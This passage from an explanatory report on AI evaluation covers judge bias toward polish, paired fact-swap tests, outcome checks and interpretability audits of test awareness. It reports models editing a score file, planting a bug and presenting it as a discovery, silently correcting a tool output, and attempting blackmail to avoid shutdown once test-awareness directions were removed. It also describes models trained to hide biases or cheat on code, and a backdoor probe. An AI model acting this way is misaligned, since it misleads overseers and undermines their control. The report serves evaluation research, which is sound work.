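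Part of the difference between 10 and 35 percentage points could arise because sound answers had less room to improve. Comparing odds instead of percentages is one way to allow for this, and the effect is still much larger for unsound answers. Polish multiplies the odds of passing by 2.25 for sound answers (from 4 to 9) and by about 5.7 for unsound answers (from about 0.18 to 1).

The table also shows how much a pass is worth. Suppose half of all answers are sound. Then:

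P(sound | pass, plain) = 80 / (80 + 15) ≈ 84%

P(sound | pass, polished) = 90 / (90 + 50) ≈ 64%

A passing grade is much weaker evidence when the answer is polished, even though polished answers pass more often. A single average pass rate would hide this difference.

A small test could produce such a pattern by chance. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects, 35 − 10 = 25 points. With n independent answers in each of the four groups, its standard error is:

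SE = √[Σ p(1 − p) / n], over the four pass rates p

That is about 11 points with 50 answers per group and 6 points with 200. A 25-point difference would be suggestive in the smaller test and clear in the larger one.

Keeping the claims the same is the hard part in practice, because a rewrite that adds an example, removes a hedge or fills in a missing step also changes the substance. Someone other than the judge should compare the two versions claim by claim. The study by Wen and colleagues could not provide these four numbers because it compared answers from two versions of a model rather than two versions of the same answer.

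### Changing the facts and changing the wording

The two-by-two test examines the judge, but an evaluator can also test the model by changing one decisive fact in a question and leaving the rest alone. If "the patient's kidneys are healthy" becomes "the patient's kidneys are failing", the recommended dose of many drugs should change. A model that gives the same dose for one of these drugs, with an equally persuasive explanation, has not used the fact to choose the dose, even if the explanation mentions it.

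Moore and Gottlieb give a moral example in which a couple wants a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father insists on conceiving the child with the wife through sex and asks her to keep it secret. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent. A competent reasoner should judge the two very differently. But the versions differ in several ways, so a model could tell them apart just from the mention of sex or a clinic. A stricter pair would use the clinic in both and change only whether the husband knows.

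Haas and colleagues propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details in each test question. In an example from UAB Reporter, hiding something from a spouse is usually wrong but can be fine when planning a surprise party, and whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday doesn't matter.

An evaluator can also run the opposite check, keeping the facts the same and changing the wording. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same moral questions depending on whether they had to choose an option or reply briefly in their own words. If a model has a settled view on a question, two opposite answers can't both represent it accurately.

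Checking that a model's answer stays the same when the wording changes is not enough, and neither is checking that it changes when a decisive fact does. A model that always answers "unsafe" is perfectly consistent across rewordings, and if half the cases are unsafe, it gets half of them right. But it never gets both answers right on a pair of cases where a decisive fact changes the correct answer. A model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" at random changes its answer in half of these pairs but gets both right in only a quarter. Scoring pairs together is therefore much more informative than scoring each question separately.

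Shaib and colleagues' tests with synonyms, antonyms and paraphrases follow the same logic. Passing such tests is good evidence that the model's answer depends on the decisive fact, but it does not show that the written explanation describes how the model used that fact.

### Checking outcomes

Checking outcomes directly avoids most problems with style, but only if the checks are thorough. Wen and colleagues give an example in which a trained model's incorrect program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also incorrect, but it passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

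A model that acts as an agent may also be able to alter the evidence. In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. In another, it failed to find a software bug, planned to insert one itself and presented it as a discovery. Either result could have impressed a judge who saw only the reported score or the bug report. The evaluator has to measure the result independently and keep the measurements where the model can't change them.

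In another case, evaluators rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model used the calculator and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its answer was correct, but anyone relying on the model to report what its tools returned would be misinformed.

Outcome checks are also hard to apply to moral advice, which may have no agreed result to measure. And a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

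### Internal readings in the J-space audits

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for such recognition inside the model. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario in which it has access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. Before Claude wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

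Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 normal runs. In 71 percent of them, it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the lens directions for just under 30 words and word fragments related to testing, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". With these removed, Claude mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 percent. In most of the altered runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

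An evaluator who looked only at behavior would have recorded a perfect score in the normal runs. That score was accurate for the scenario but overstated how well Claude would behave if it did not suspect a test. The refusals in the altered runs count in Claude's favor, because its ethical arguments there did not depend on calling the situation unreal.

In a commentary on the paper, Nanda suggests a simpler explanation, that removing these directions may mainly have stopped Claude from writing words like "test". Once a model has written that it is being tested, it is likely to act accordingly, so blocking the words could change Claude's behavior even if it still recognized the test. Nanda still expects some real effect, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the normal runs where it did not mention a test.

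There were about 52 such runs (29 percent of 180). If the true rate of blackmail in them had been 7 percent, as in the altered runs, the chance of seeing none would have been:

(1 − 0.072)^52 ≈ 0.02

That supports Nanda's expectation, though the calculation treats the runs as independent even though they came from only six prompts. Removing a similar number of unrelated words would be a useful further comparison.

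In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on interpretability and received fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported invented progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while Claude was reading the results, so it had apparently taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. Its answer contained no hint of this. Nanda found this example impressive because he would not have thought of the explanation himself.

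#### Models with known faults

Researchers need models with known dispositions to test whether the lens can detect hidden ones. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to favor what reward models were supposedly biased toward, such as chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readouts at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the lens's readouts for a comparison model without this training, or in the logit lens's readouts for the trained model.

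Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent in the model's readouts when its answer began with "I", but almost absent from a normal model's readouts. Safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it.

However, much of the signal was already there after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The words may partly reflect those documents rather than an intention to cheat. Nanda similarly says of the other model that this kind of narrow training can leave a model thinking about one subject all the time. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to notice.

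Success on a model with a planted fault is weak evidence that a method will find a natural one. A probe developed at Anthropic scored 99.3 percent, on a scale where 50 is chance, at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own RLHF-trained model, which wrote misleading programs that nobody had intended, and found that it did little better than chance.

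#### Measuring awareness of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also turned the lens into a numerical score for test awareness. For each position in a text, they compared the lens probabilities of two words with those of 100 unrelated words:

score = average log P("fictional", "simulation") − average log P(control words)

They averaged this over the middle layers and compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into a written description. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. When one flagged and one unflagged position were picked at random, the flagged one had the higher lens score 85 percent of the time.

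This is respectable agreement, but using the score to raise alarms would produce many false ones. With a score of this quality, a cutoff that caught 80 percent of the positions flagged by the other method would also catch roughly 25 percent of the rest. That would be about 158 flagged positions and more than 23,000 others. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would match the other method, which can be wrong too.

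The score is more useful for comparing whole sets of prompts. When researchers rewrote evaluation prompts to look more like real use while keeping the same task, the average score fell in all 11 sets, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. This is another reason to vary the wording of a test, because a prompt that looks artificial may measure how a model behaves when it suspects an evaluation. Of the 16 evaluations they compared with real use, only ten scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

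#### Using the readings in an audit

An AI investigator can also use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave one six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. In one transcript, the model refused to use compromising information and explained its ethical reasons without mentioning a test. The investigator had to decide whether the model had still recognized that it was being tested.

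The investigator did about as well with lens readouts as with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts. On the other two, it did much worse with the lens, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 10 with the autoencoder, and 6.0 against 9.9. The comparison is biased toward the autoencoder, because the correct answers came from earlier results with that method. In one of the two low-scoring cases, the lens showed "reward", but the investigator could not tell from a single word whether the model represented the fact that it was satisfying a hidden goal.

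Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. A harmful plan may have no single-word name, and a well-practiced behavior may bypass the J-space, so a readout with no alarming words is not evidence of safety on its own.

Nanda expects many false positives and sees the lens as more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. For example, if "fake" appears in the lens output while a model writes up a test result, an auditor has a reason to repeat the measurement independently. The auditor can't tell from the word alone whether the model is faking the result, suspects that the task is artificial, or has noticed that someone else's data are false.
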